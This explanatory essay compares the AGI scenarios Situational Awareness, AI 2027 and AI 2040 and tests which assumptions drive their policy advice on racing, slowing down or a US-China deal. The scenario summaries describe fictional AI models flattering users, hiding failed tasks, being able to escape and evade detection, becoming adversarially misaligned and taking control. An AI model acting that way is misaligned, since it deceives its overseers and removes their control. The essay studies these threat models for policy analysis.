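# Which Assumptions Drive the Policy Conclusions of AGI Scenarios

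## Three AGI narratives and the policies drawn from them

An AGI scenario is a dated, step-by-step story about how artificial intelligence matches and then exceeds human ability, and what companies and governments do meanwhile. Three such stories figure prominently in the policy debate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo and his team of forecasters at the AI Futures Project followed with *AI 2027* in April 2025 and *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. People draw very different policies from these texts, including a crash programme to reach superintelligence before China and a treaty with China that delays superintelligence for a decade.

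### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at the level of a capable human professional. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines it more loosely, as a system about as capable as a human across a wide range of domains. Aschenbrenner sets a narrower milestone for 2027, a model that can do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

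Timelines are forecasts of when AGI or another named milestone will arrive. Takeoff is the period between the automation of AI research and superintelligence. It is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. People who expect a fast takeoff predict a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research build better AI systems, which then do the research even faster. Robotics and laboratory biology may lag for years without interrupting this loop, because AI research is done entirely at a computer.

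The lead is the time by which the front-runner in AI is ahead of its nearest rival. It can vanish quickly because training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and alignment difficulty is how much time and work that takes. Developers can write down the rules they want and train a system towards them. But as the AI Futures Project points out, they cannot yet look inside the system to confirm that it has adopted the rules, so they have to judge from its behaviour in the cases they have seen.

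### The three storylines

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team before he released his book-length manuscript on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter 2024). He measures AI progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of "effective compute", which combines the raw computing power behind a model with the efficiency of its algorithms. Each had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. He also counts gains from what he calls unhobbling, which means fixes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving a chatbot tools. Four years of such growth separated GPT-2, which he likens to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he likens to a smart high-schooler. He projected a further 100,000-fold increase in effective compute by the end of 2027, expected a similar jump in ability to come with it, and concluded that models able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027 were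 "strikingly plausible".

The chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* describes the takeoff. Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, soon at ten or more times human speed, and that this workforce could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He raises two objections himself. Experiments need computing power, and the automated researchers would have no more of it than human ones. The last tenth of a researcher's job might also resist automation. He answers that the automated researchers would use the same computing power at least ten times more effectively, and that automating the last tenth would delay the takeoff by only a couple of years. In his scenario, superintelligence therefore still arrives before 2030.

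In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to impose its will on all rivals. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground campaign. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could matter as much, and that a lead of months might be enough if takeoff is fast. He also warns against underestimating China. It can make usable AI chips, at two to three times the cost for the same performance, and it builds power stations far faster than the United States does. Given the weak security at American companies, it could also steal the key algorithms or the model weights.

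In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the response will be a government AGI effort by 2027 or 2028. He expects leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The arrangement would be closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing than to outright nationalisation. By mid-2026 no such project existed, according to a two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, though his deadline had not yet passed. In *Parting Thoughts*, he calls the whole sequence the single most likely course of the decade, with very large error bars.

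The AI Futures Project wrote a story with footnotes, whereas Aschenbrenner wrote essays. Kokotajlo had published an earlier year-by-year forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. He meant to carry it through to AGI but stopped at 2026. The new scenario continues to AGI, mostly month by month, and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors trail it by three to nine months. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster, so a week of work yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. In mid-2026 China, which has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, responds by nationalising its AI research around one company, DeepCent, which is about six months behind.

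In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research. The safety team finds that if the model escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. OpenBrain keeps it in-house. The only people who know what it can do are the immediate team, the company's leadership, a few dozen officials, and Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years. In February officials discuss nationalising OpenBrain, but the President decides to wait. China then steals Agent-2's weights in fragments from 25 servers at once.

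The signs of misalignment build slowly. Agent-1 already flatters its users, and in a few rigged demonstrations it hides evidence that it failed a task. OpenBrain's researchers cannot tell whether their training made it honest in general or only about things they can check. By September 2027 the company has Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Frontiers*, 300,000 copies of it, thinking at about 50 times human speed, make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Then OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned, meaning it works against its developers' intentions.

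An Oversight Committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain moves on to Agent-5, humans become unnecessary to AI development, and they eventually lose control. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain holds back and develops a safer system.

AI 2027 treats its account up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because that part mostly extends existing trends in straight lines. During 2027, the scenario has AI go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outclassing all humans at everything. It calls this pace roughly a median guess and allows that it could be about five times faster or slower. The transition could therefore take anywhere from some ten weeks to about five years, a range that covers very different kinds of takeoff.

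*AI 2027* describes itself in its introduction as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gives predictive accuracy as its goal. A footnote says that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and expresses the opposite hope, that the events depicted never happen.

The third narrative, *AI 2040*, came out on 9 July 2026 and is credited to Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. Unlike the same group's earlier work, it is "a recommendation, not a prediction", which they say is what "Plan A" in the title signals, though they think the plan is plausible enough to aim for. Scott Alexander calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The subtitle of the group's own announcement is more reserved, describing it as the least bad plan they currently know of.

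In this story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the scenario's call for a deal among all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, under which companies in several countries scale up slowly and no country sprints to the goal. Larsen told Axios that development would then take many years, maybe a decade, rather than the single year it might take on the present course. The extra time is meant to help with loss of control over AI, policymaking that is too slow, concentration of power and mass unemployment.

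As participants in the discussion under the announcement describe Plan A, the parties would slow AI development mainly by deliberately holding back progress in algorithms, while computing power kept growing and research findings stayed public. The document also briefly sketches alternatives, including Plan S, which aims at a much longer delay. One author conceded in the same discussion that Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

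The default date has also moved. In the group's earlier story, AI surpasses all humans by the end of 2027, while in the later one superintelligence arrives in 2030 if there is no deal.

### Four policy conclusions

The mildest conclusion readers draw from these texts is that governments should prepare now for very capable AI through transparency, security and monitoring. Aschenbrenner explicitly called for security in June 2024, when he wanted the AI companies locked down at once, before key breakthroughs leaked in the following 12 to 24 months. AI 2027, published in 2025, expresses only the hope that it will "help us all prepare", and readers infer the measures from what goes wrong in the plot. China gets the weights because OpenBrain has built defences against criminal gangs but not against states, so readers conclude that governments should demand better security. Hardly anyone outside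 the company knows what Agent-2 can do, so they conclude that governments should demand transparency.

Aschenbrenner argues openly for the race conclusion, that the United States should reach superintelligence first, under tight security and with state involvement. In his closing chapter he writes that America must lead and therefore cannot simply pause. His position on the government's role is less clear. He says his main claim about the Project is descriptive, that it will happen whether anyone likes it or not. Yet in the same chapter he calls it the only sane option, and he argues that if a government project is inevitable, an early one is better than a late one, because officials will need the extra years to secure the laboratories and build a working organisation. That argument fails if the government would otherwise have stayed out. His other grounds do not depend on the forecast. He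 thinks that no private company can withstand Chinese espionage, and that no chief executive should have sole command of such a weapon.

Others soon took up the idea. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure such an effort, cites a formal recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project for AGI", and credits Aschenbrenner's essay with bringing the prospect into the mainstream. That credit shows the essay's reputation among people who favour a project, but not that the commission got its view from him. The case for racing is harder to find in *AI 2027*, because the branch in which America races ends with humans losing control. Only the theft of Agent-2 supports racing, and it is a stronger argument for tight security than for speed.

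The spend-the-lead conclusion is that the front-runner should slow down when warning signs appear and use its lead for safety work. Aschenbrenner also draws this conclusion, as part of his case for racing. He argues that a healthy lead lets a country "cash in" some of it when safety demands, perhaps by delaying six months in the middle of the takeoff. A two-month lead would leave no margin, while a two-year lead would leave time to deal with the problems. In his account, the race and the slowdown belong to one policy, because the country needs the lead to have time for safety work.

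The slowdown ending of the 2025 scenario also shows the spend-the-lead policy at work. The two branches share the same world and evidence of misalignment until the committee votes, and the branch that slows down ends better, which invites readers to approve of the policy. But the scenario's authors never recommend it. In a caveat to that ending, reproduced in *AI 202X*, a later scenario on the forum LessWrong, they say that they do not endorse many of the actions in it and that its technical assumptions about alignment are optimistic. They add in their notes that it was the harder ending to write, because they had to steer a bad situation towards a good outcome. The ending is therefore weak evidence that slowing down would lead to safety. Readers can reasonably draw the spend-the-lead policy from the scenario, but they cannot cite its authors as endorsing it.

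The deal conclusion is that the United States and China should agree on a verified delay of superintelligence. The 2040 text is unambiguous on this point, and Kokotajlo said the same on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) presents Plan A as his proposal for what should happen.

Aschenbrenner had considered such a treaty two years earlier and found the hope "fanciful". If both governments took AGI seriously enough to fear it, he argued, they would also understand that a few months' lead could settle the balance of power for good. Each would have a strong motive to cheat and would know that the other did too. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so that secretly building a few more would have changed little. An agreement to hold back superintelligence would be more like disarmament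 to near zero, where a single hidden project could overturn the balance of power. He shares Plan A's view of the danger and disagrees mostly about whether anyone can verify a slowdown and how much a cheater would gain.

He does propose a different bargain with China, to be offered once it is clear that America will win the race. America would offer non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules and a ban on proliferation. This bargain includes no joint delay, and it assumes the race that Plan A is meant to prevent.

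The same ideas about fast-improving AI and a Chinese rival support conflicting advice, so the conflict must come from somewhere in the stories. Some details cannot be the source. In AI 2027, Agent-2's weights are stolen in 4% fragments, each transferred in less than five minutes, but the case for better security would be just as strong if a disgruntled engineer had carried them out on a hard drive. The size of the lead may matter. Aschenbrenner wants a two-year lead and says that two months would leave no room for caution, while OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind. Someone who expects a lead of three to nine months may have to reconsider advice that assumes two years. The arrival date, the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment fall between these two examples, and the question for each is whether the four conclusions depend on it.

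## How to test whether a conclusion depends on a detail

To test whether a recommendation depends on a detail of a scenario, a reader can write the recommendation down and keep its wording fixed, replace the detail with a plausible alternative, and work out what else in the scenario would change as a result. If she would no longer give the same advice, the recommendation depends on that detail; otherwise, the detail is only illustrative.

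Scenario authors leave readers to do most of the work of finding out which details a conclusion depends on. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project team behind AI 2027, acknowledges that a scenario does not make clear which details are important to its conclusions, and that debates about it can get stuck on minor ones. A narrative also hides how confident its authors are, because it is awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability". The team used footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements to reduce both problems.

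The result of the replacement test depends on how the recommendation is worded and which alternatives are tried. "Better security at AI companies" still follows after almost any change to AI 2027, whereas "security that can stop Chinese intelligence within a year" depends on a hostile state and an early date. Any assumption can look essential if the replacement is extreme enough, so it helps to use the scenario's own range where it gives one. A takeoff of about five years, for example, falls within the range that AI 2027 allows.

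The reader also has to follow the change through the rest of the plot. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that the team could adjust the scenario's computing figures late in the writing without much effect on the story. Moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029, or making it twice as fast or slow, would have required a lot of rewriting, so they made few such changes. The amount of rewriting is a rough clue to what matters, but the plot can depend on a detail that doesn't affect the policy conclusion. For example, a leaked memo puts pressure on the committee that decides OpenBrain's course. Without it, the story would need a new scene, but the advice on whether to slow down or race would be the same.

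### Assumption-Based Planning

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed an early form of this test for the US Army. The Army was trying to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead and had been extrapolating from trends, which became a poor guide after the Soviet empire collapsed. The RAND group instead started from an existing plan and looked for the beliefs about the future it depended on.

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's operations or plans. An assumption is important if its negation would significantly change those operations or plans, and vulnerable if a plausible event would make it fail by the furthest date the planners consider. An assumption can have either property without the other.

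The effort spent on an assumption doesn't show how important it is. In one RAND example, the Army had spent a lot of money and energy preparing to fight alongside the forces of other nations. The assumption that it would do so is unimportant by the RAND definition, because the Army's operations would stay the same if it fought alone. The Army also assumed that its long-range weapons would be effective, and its whole concept would be in trouble if they were not.

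The RAND group read the draft doctrine, interviewed the people who had written it, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions. The documents stated fifteen of these openly and left eight implicit. Dewar and colleagues later judged that, in the sample they printed, only the implicit ones were arguably important. Readers of AGI scenarios tend to argue about what is stated openly, such as dates and model names, so they may miss the assumptions that matter more. To find implicit assumptions, the group advises looking at statements that reflect a choice. An army that stresses offensive operations must believe something that makes attack the better option, whereas a promise to produce the best soldiers reveals nothing, because no army would plan to produce the worst. By the same reasoning, "America must get there first" is worth examining for hidden assumptions and "AI should be developed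 responsibly" is not.

Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaces the word "important" with "load-bearing", meaning the assumptions on which a plan's success most heavily depends. His example is a romantic dinner at a restaurant, which depends on the guest being free that evening. That assumption is equally load-bearing for a first date and a spouse's birthday, but it may be very vulnerable for the date and is fairly safe for the birthday. Nasty surprises come mostly from assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

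The replacement test differs from Dewar's method in two ways. First, it allows only plausible alternatives, so it combines his two properties, load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption that nothing plausible could overturn never counts as load-bearing, whereas Dewar would list it and then set it aside as invulnerable. Second, and more important in practice, Dewar asks whether a plan would still succeed, while the replacement test checks whether it would still be the best advice. If alignment turned out to be harder than expected, slowing down would help less, but it might still be better than racing. A critic who shows that a policy does badly in some altered world therefore also has to show that a rival policy would do better there.

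New evidence about the world can quickly change how vulnerable an assumption is, but whether the assumption is load-bearing depends on the argument. Dewar describes a proposed 1987 Army doctrine that implicitly assumed the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. This was reasonable at the time but far from certain, and the planners changed the doctrine to address it. The assumption later became much safer, although the logic of the doctrine had not changed.

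### How likely a story is, and how likely its conclusion is

A detailed story is almost always improbable as a whole, but that is a poor guide to whether the advice drawn from it is sound. Suppose a scenario contains eight independent details, each with a 70% chance of coming true. The chance that all eight come true is 0.7⁸, or about 5.8%. If the policy conclusion depends on only two of them, the chance that both hold is 0.7², or 49%. The 70% is invented, but the gap appears with any similar figure.

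Lempert (2012), in *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses*, observes that adding detail to make a scenario more relevant also makes it less likely. Lifland says AI 2027 aims to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He puts the probability of the specific goals the story gives its misaligned AI at perhaps 10% or 20%, and adds that any single guess about an AI's exact goals would be unlikely to be right.

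A scenario that takes the most likely event at every step can still be unlikely as a whole. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always takes the likelier option will leave it out every time, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%. If there are several possible surprises of this kind, a story that includes none of them is very improbable. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few.

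The eight details of a real scenario are not independent. If AI research speeds up sharply, several other details become more likely, including a panicked government and an AI that its developers do not understand. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each detail has a 90% chance in the fast case and a 50% chance in the slow case. The average chance of each detail is still 70%.

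| How the details are related | All eight come true | The two that the conclusion needs come true |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.8% | 49% |
| Linked through fast or slow progress | 22% | 53% |
| All stand or fall together | 70% | 70% |

Positive correlation between details raises the odds of the full story much more than those of the conclusion, which narrows the gap between them. But when two details tend to exclude each other, as a long lead and a close race do, the chance that both hold could be as low as 40% even if each has a 70% chance by itself.

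A conclusion is more likely to hold if more than one route leads to it. Suppose the advice follows if details A and B both hold, and each independently has a 70% chance, so the pair has a 49% chance. If the advice would also follow from a second, unrelated pair with the same odds, the chance that at least one pair holds is 74%. If the two routes share a detail, so that the advice needs A together with either B or C, the chance is 64%. Each further route that needs A adds less, and the total can never exceed the 70% chance of A itself. A is then a load-bearing assumption, because every route to the conclusion depends on it.

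A critic who multiplies the odds of every detail in AI 2027 and rejects its lessons because the product is small has made a mistake, since the lessons may not depend on every detail. But a scenario's defenders still need to say which assumptions its conclusion requires and how likely those are. If the advice requires four independent assumptions rather than two, each 70% likely, the chance that all of them hold drops from 49% to 24%. Readers are unlikely to notice this on their own, because vivid stories tend to make people overestimate the odds.

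A policy can be justified even if its premises are less than 50% likely to be true, just as it can make sense to insure a house that will probably never burn down. A 10% chance may be enough if the measure is cheap and the harm it prevents is very large, but a measure that risks war or costs trillions of dollars needs a much higher probability.

### Changing several assumptions at once

Replacing one element at a time can miss an assumption that matters. For example, the conclusion that the front-runner should spend its lead on safety work holds only if the lead lasts at least as long as that work takes. If the work takes five years, the conclusion fails whether the lead is two months or two years. A reader who assumes five years and tests only those two leads would wrongly classify the length of the lead as an illustrative detail.

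Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert proposed scenario discovery, which varies all the inputs together to find the conditions in which a policy fails. As Bryant (2009) describes in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, analysts run a simulation model over many combinations of uncertain inputs and mark the runs in which a candidate policy performs poorly. An algorithm then searches for "boxes", which are simple limits on a few inputs that enclose as many of the failures as possible. A box might consist of growth above one value and efficiency below another. Its density is the share of runs inside it that are failures, and its coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside it. A larger box usually has higher coverage but lower density.

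In an invented example for the spend-the-lead conclusion, the lead is 2, 6, 12 or 24 months, the safety work takes 1, 3, 12 or 60 months, and the policy fails whenever the work takes longer than the lead. The policy fails in 7 of the 16 combinations. The box "safety work takes 60 months" contains 4 combinations, all of them failures, so its density is 100% but its coverage is only 57%. The wider box "safety work takes 12 months or more" contains 8 combinations and 6 of the 7 failures, so its density is 75% and its coverage is 86%. Adding the company's name or the route of a leak as inputs would multiply the number of runs, but no useful box would depend on them.

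Real applications are larger, usually with hundreds to thousands of model runs, according to Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, reran Bryant and Lempert's original case, an American proposal to get 25% of electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025, to find the conditions under which the policy would cost too much. The analysis used nine uncertain inputs, such as the cost of producing biofuel and the response of oil supply to price, and 882 runs of an existing economic model. For another case, on Europe's energy system, they generated 20,000 runs.

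The result still depends partly on the analyst, who chooses which inputs to include, what counts as failure, and which rule the algorithm uses to make its cuts. The standard algorithm starts with a box that holds every run and repeatedly cuts off a slice along one input to raise the share of failures in what remains. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen found that its simplest rule for choosing the slice favoured inputs that come in categories, because removing a whole category discards many runs at once. More lenient rules, which account for how much data each cut discards, did as well or better in all three of their cases.

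Lempert argues that this approach should change the meaning of "scenario" to a concise summary of the conditions in which a proposed policy would miss its goals. Such a scenario starts from a policy, whereas AI 2027 described a future first and readers then drew policies from it.

Scenario discovery needs a model that turns assumptions into policy outcomes, and the AGI narratives do not come with one. AI 2027 has numerical forecasts of things such as computing power, dates, takeoff and the AI's likely goals, but they do not calculate whether a slowdown ends better than a race. Lifland says the timeline and takeoff forecasts mainly explained the authors' reasoning. For now, a reader has to judge the effect of each replacement without a simulation.

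### One story or several

Scenario writers can do some of this testing by hand if they write several scenarios and state what each assumes. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built such a set between August 2024 and April 2025. Its researchers began with 25 parameters that could alter major decisions, such as where to invest billions or what safety research to prioritise. They cut these to nine, each either true or false. One was a "narrow" American lead over China, defined as less than a year. Another was "scalable alignment", meaning a known method that reliably gives AI systems their developers' goals even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work.

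Nine yes-or-no parameters allow 512 combinations. The team discarded those that were inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers and grouped the rest. As they grouped them, they checked whether changing one parameter altered a scenario's implications or only produced a minor variation on the same story. This check is close to the replacement test, but they applied it to a scenario's implications instead of one fixed recommendation.

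None of their nine parameters is an arrival date. They also considered a sudden takeoff, defined as a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month, but left it out because they thought it mostly made misalignment more likely. Someone who thinks takeoff speed also determines how much a lead is worth would have included it.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each opens with its baseline assumptions, so a reader who disagrees with one can reject it without searching the plot for it. The Plateau scenario, for example, assumes that larger models hit a hard ceiling, that AI agents struggle with long tasks, that businesses adopt AI slowly, and that funding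 for huge training facilities dries up.

The two endings of AI 2027 differ only after the committee votes on whether to slow down. Comparing them shows the assumed effects of that decision, but not whether slowing down would be good advice if AGI came ten years later or the rival were two years behind.

Plateau is a useful test of the four conclusions, however likely or unlikely it is. In one ending, a last very large training run disappoints, AI stocks crash, and AI ends up as a set of useful products. The world then has no superintelligence to race towards, delay by treaty or slow down for. In the other ending, the run succeeds and a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download. A research collective removes the safeguards in December 2027, and automated attacks hit retailers, logistics networks and local governments. Security and monitoring would have been worth having in that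 world too, even though nothing in it resembles superintelligence.

A set of five scenarios also has weaknesses. The researchers left out futures in which powerful open models cause no serious misuse. They say they did this because misuse matters more for policy, not because the alternative was unlikely, so the number of scenarios that end badly doesn't indicate how likely a bad ending is. Lempert also reports a wider concern in the literature that preferring a few detailed, self-consistent scenarios tends to exclude surprises. Discarding combinations as inconsistent can have that effect.

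### Ten elements and four conclusions

The table below applies the replacement test to ten elements of AI 2027 and Situational Awareness. Both contain the 2027 date and a takeoff of about a year. The other elements come from AI 2027, though Situational Awareness also discusses theft, leads and the time needed for safety work. "Same" means that the replacement would not change the advice, and "may change" means that it plausibly would. The entries are judgements, and some are open to dispute.

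| Element | Plausible replacement | Preparation | Race | Spend the lead | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year is 2027 | The mid-2030s | Same, less urgent | May change | May change | May change |
| The companies are OpenBrain and DeepCent | Other American and Chinese developers | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| China steals the model weights | The theft fails | Same | Only through the lead | Only through the lead | Only through the lead |
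| A whistleblower's memo reaches the press | Officials learn of the danger from the company | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| A committee votes on slowing down | The President decides | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| The AI has one particular set of goals | It has other goals that conflict with its developers' intentions | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| The AI kills people with a bioweapon | It takes control by other means | Same | Same | Same | Same |
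| Takeoff lasts one year | Five years | Same | May change | May change | May change |
| The lead is two months | Two years | Same | May change | May change | May change |
| Developers solve alignment within months | It takes a decade | Same | May change | May change | May change |

The five elements with "same" in every column are illustrative. The bioweapon is the most dramatic of them, and Lifland treats it as replaceable. He says that the bad outcome is overdetermined once people defer to misaligned AI systems that run everything, and that the weapon is just the mechanism the team chose. The AI's goals are replaceable too. In the story, it comes to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any purpose, but any goals that conflict with what its developers want would support the argument equally well. Giving the AI harmless goals would change the advice, but it would also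 change the assumed difficulty of alignment, not just the details of its failure.

Whether a detail is illustrative depends on the conclusion being tested, so a detail that is illustrative for these four conclusions may be essential to a narrower one. The case for tighter control of DNA synthesis as a defence against hostile AI depends on something like the bioweapon. The case for a law to protect whistleblowers depends on employees who would speak out and a company that would otherwise stay silent.

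The theft of the weights is a mixed case. The call for better security requires only that China might steal them, not that it succeeds. The theft matters to the other conclusions because it narrows OpenBrain's lead over China. Lifland says that China was well behind before the theft and only a few months behind at the time of the vote. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* puts the gap at two months when OpenBrain has to decide about Agent-4. OpenBrain would have more time if the theft failed, but also if China's own researchers were slower, so the advice depends on the length of the lead, whatever its cause.

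The preparation column hardly changes because its conclusion requires only two weak assumptions. Very capable AI must be plausible soon enough to matter, and the proposed measures must be cheap enough to be worth taking even if that AI does not arrive. Most of these measures are what Dewar calls hedging actions, steps taken now in case an assumption fails. His example is a planner with an unreliable car who asks today whether he could borrow a neighbour's on Friday. The "same" entries hold for modest measures, but security strong enough to keep out a hostile state could be expensive and could slow research, so a person who expects AGI in 2050 may reasonably refuse to pay for it today.

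Such a broad conclusion gives little guidance in a crisis. A government that has secured its laboratories and set up monitoring will learn of the warning signs in time, but it will still have to decide how to respond. The other three conclusions recommend a response, and each depends on more assumptions. Racing makes sense only if being first brings a lasting advantage and the winner can control what it has built. Spending the lead makes sense only if the lead is long enough for the safety work. A deal works only if both governments prefer delay to victory and inspectors can catch cheating. The AI Futures Project urges people to propose policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds. Preparation easily meets that standard, but the more specific conclusions would have to be shown to meet it.

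Some of these requirements are missing from the table because they are not events in either plot. All of the narratives assume that progress continues as far as AGI, which does not happen in Plateau. Verification matters mainly to the deal conclusion. The value of being first and the reward for cheating on a treaty depend largely on takeoff speed and the size of the lead. That leaves the arrival date, the speed of takeoff, the size of the lead and the difficulty of alignment for closer study. Each may change three of the four conclusions.

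A scenario's assumptions also affect one another. A two-month lead is a sixth of a one-year takeoff but only a thirtieth of a five-year one, so a reader who changes the takeoff from one year to five also changes how much the lead matters, even if it is still two months.

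## The case that the detail is only illustrative

By the replacement test, moving AGI from 2027 to the mid-2030s may change three of the four conclusions. Before publication, the AI 2027 team considered a smaller change, moving the story back by about a year, but left it in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, says that his median for AGI, the date by which he gives it a 50% chance of having arrived, had slipped to 2028 by then. He says a later date would have meant a long rewrite and "didn't really change any of the implications".

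Lifland gives the dates in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post from the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had held a median of 2027 since late 2022 and still held it when the team began its first draft in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before the scenario was published with its 2027 date. His main reason was an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing for the scenario's own timelines forecast.

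Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely single year, or the mode of his forecast. The mode can fall well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over the following decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the chance that AGI arrives after 2027 is 75%.

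Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's drafts in a livelier style, says in Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and "because it would be annoying to change". He suggests reading the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario, meaning there is about a one in five chance that events move at least that quickly. Lifland's median at the time was 2031.

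Some readers thought using the modal year was disingenuous. One co-author replied that it was fine as long as the year fell roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the team was open about it. The team did disclose its later median in the scenario's first footnote, but several newspapers, including *The Guardian*, still implied that the team had been confident of 2027. Lifland told AXRP that the title was one reason people fixed on the year. Kokotajlo has said that, of his three favourite titles, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like", the one without a year, would have been better in hindsight. Putting the year in the title worked against the team's view that the year is replaceable.

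### What the team tried to get right

In the AXRP interview released in August 2026, Lifland says the team tried to write what they thought most likely on the high-level points, such as misalignment and government involvement. But they had to fill in specifics they knew were unlikely, including the AI's exact goals and the bioweapon, which he regards as just one route to an overdetermined outcome.

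He holds other parts of the plot just as loosely. OpenBrain tries particular safety techniques at particular stages, but he values these details only as proof that a plausible sequence exists. The team also doesn't feel strongly about the two years between superintelligence in December 2027 and the AI's open takeover in 2030. They think humans have already passed the point of no return by the end of 2027.

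The team did not consider human extinction, the most shocking event in the race ending, clearly more likely than not. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, because sparing people would take very little of its resources, and says many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. The overdetermined outcome must therefore be the loss of control, whether or not people die. This matters little to most of the policy argument, because governments have strong reasons to avoid a permanent loss of control even if everyone survives. It matters more when extinction in particular is used to justify a very costly policy, because the writers thought extinction was only about 50% likely even in a world run by misaligned AI.

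The team has also identified the point in the scenario after which it is no longer confident. It runs a four-hour tabletop exercise in which 8 to 14 people simulate the development of AGI. The exercise begins in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page calls this the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The team thinks that governments are unlikely to intervene in a big way before someone automates the work of a research engineer, and that no AI company is likely to become secure enough in the near future to stop China from stealing its AI. After April 2027 the exercises go in very different directions. The AI follows human intentions in some but not others, and a few end in a world war.

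Everything up to that point supports better security and monitoring. The evidence for racing, slowing down or making a deal comes later, from the discovery that Agent-4 is misaligned, the committee's vote and the two endings. The team's claim to accuracy is therefore weakest for the events that the more specific conclusions rely on.

### What the research supplements contributed

Five research supplements accompany the scenario. How much they shaped the story matters to the defence, because a date or plot turn that came from a model would deserve more trust than one a writer chose. Kokotajlo and Lifland later tried to reconstruct from memory how each supplement had affected the story.

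| Supplement | Question | Effect on the story, in Kokotajlo's account |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | How much computing power will AI companies have? | The team imported the results directly, beginning with a first version in early 2024 |
| AI goals | What would the AI want? | Early versions were largely responsible for the goals in the plot |
| Security | Could China steal the weights? | Between a check and a direct source: it confirmed that theft was likely and informed decisions about cyberattacks |
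| Takeoff | How quickly does automated research lead to superintelligence? | It informed the choice of milestones and how much each speeds up research, and otherwise served mostly as a check |
| Timelines | When will AI match the best human coders? | A crude early version helped to set 2027, and later versions served mostly as a check |

The takeoff entry is the least certain. The team first wrote a practice scenario using a simplified version of an existing model by the researcher Tom Davidson, then scrapped most of that scenario. Kokotajlo says an early version of the team's own takeoff model may have changed the pace of the story significantly, but neither he nor Lifland is sure. They were still working on that model at the last minute.

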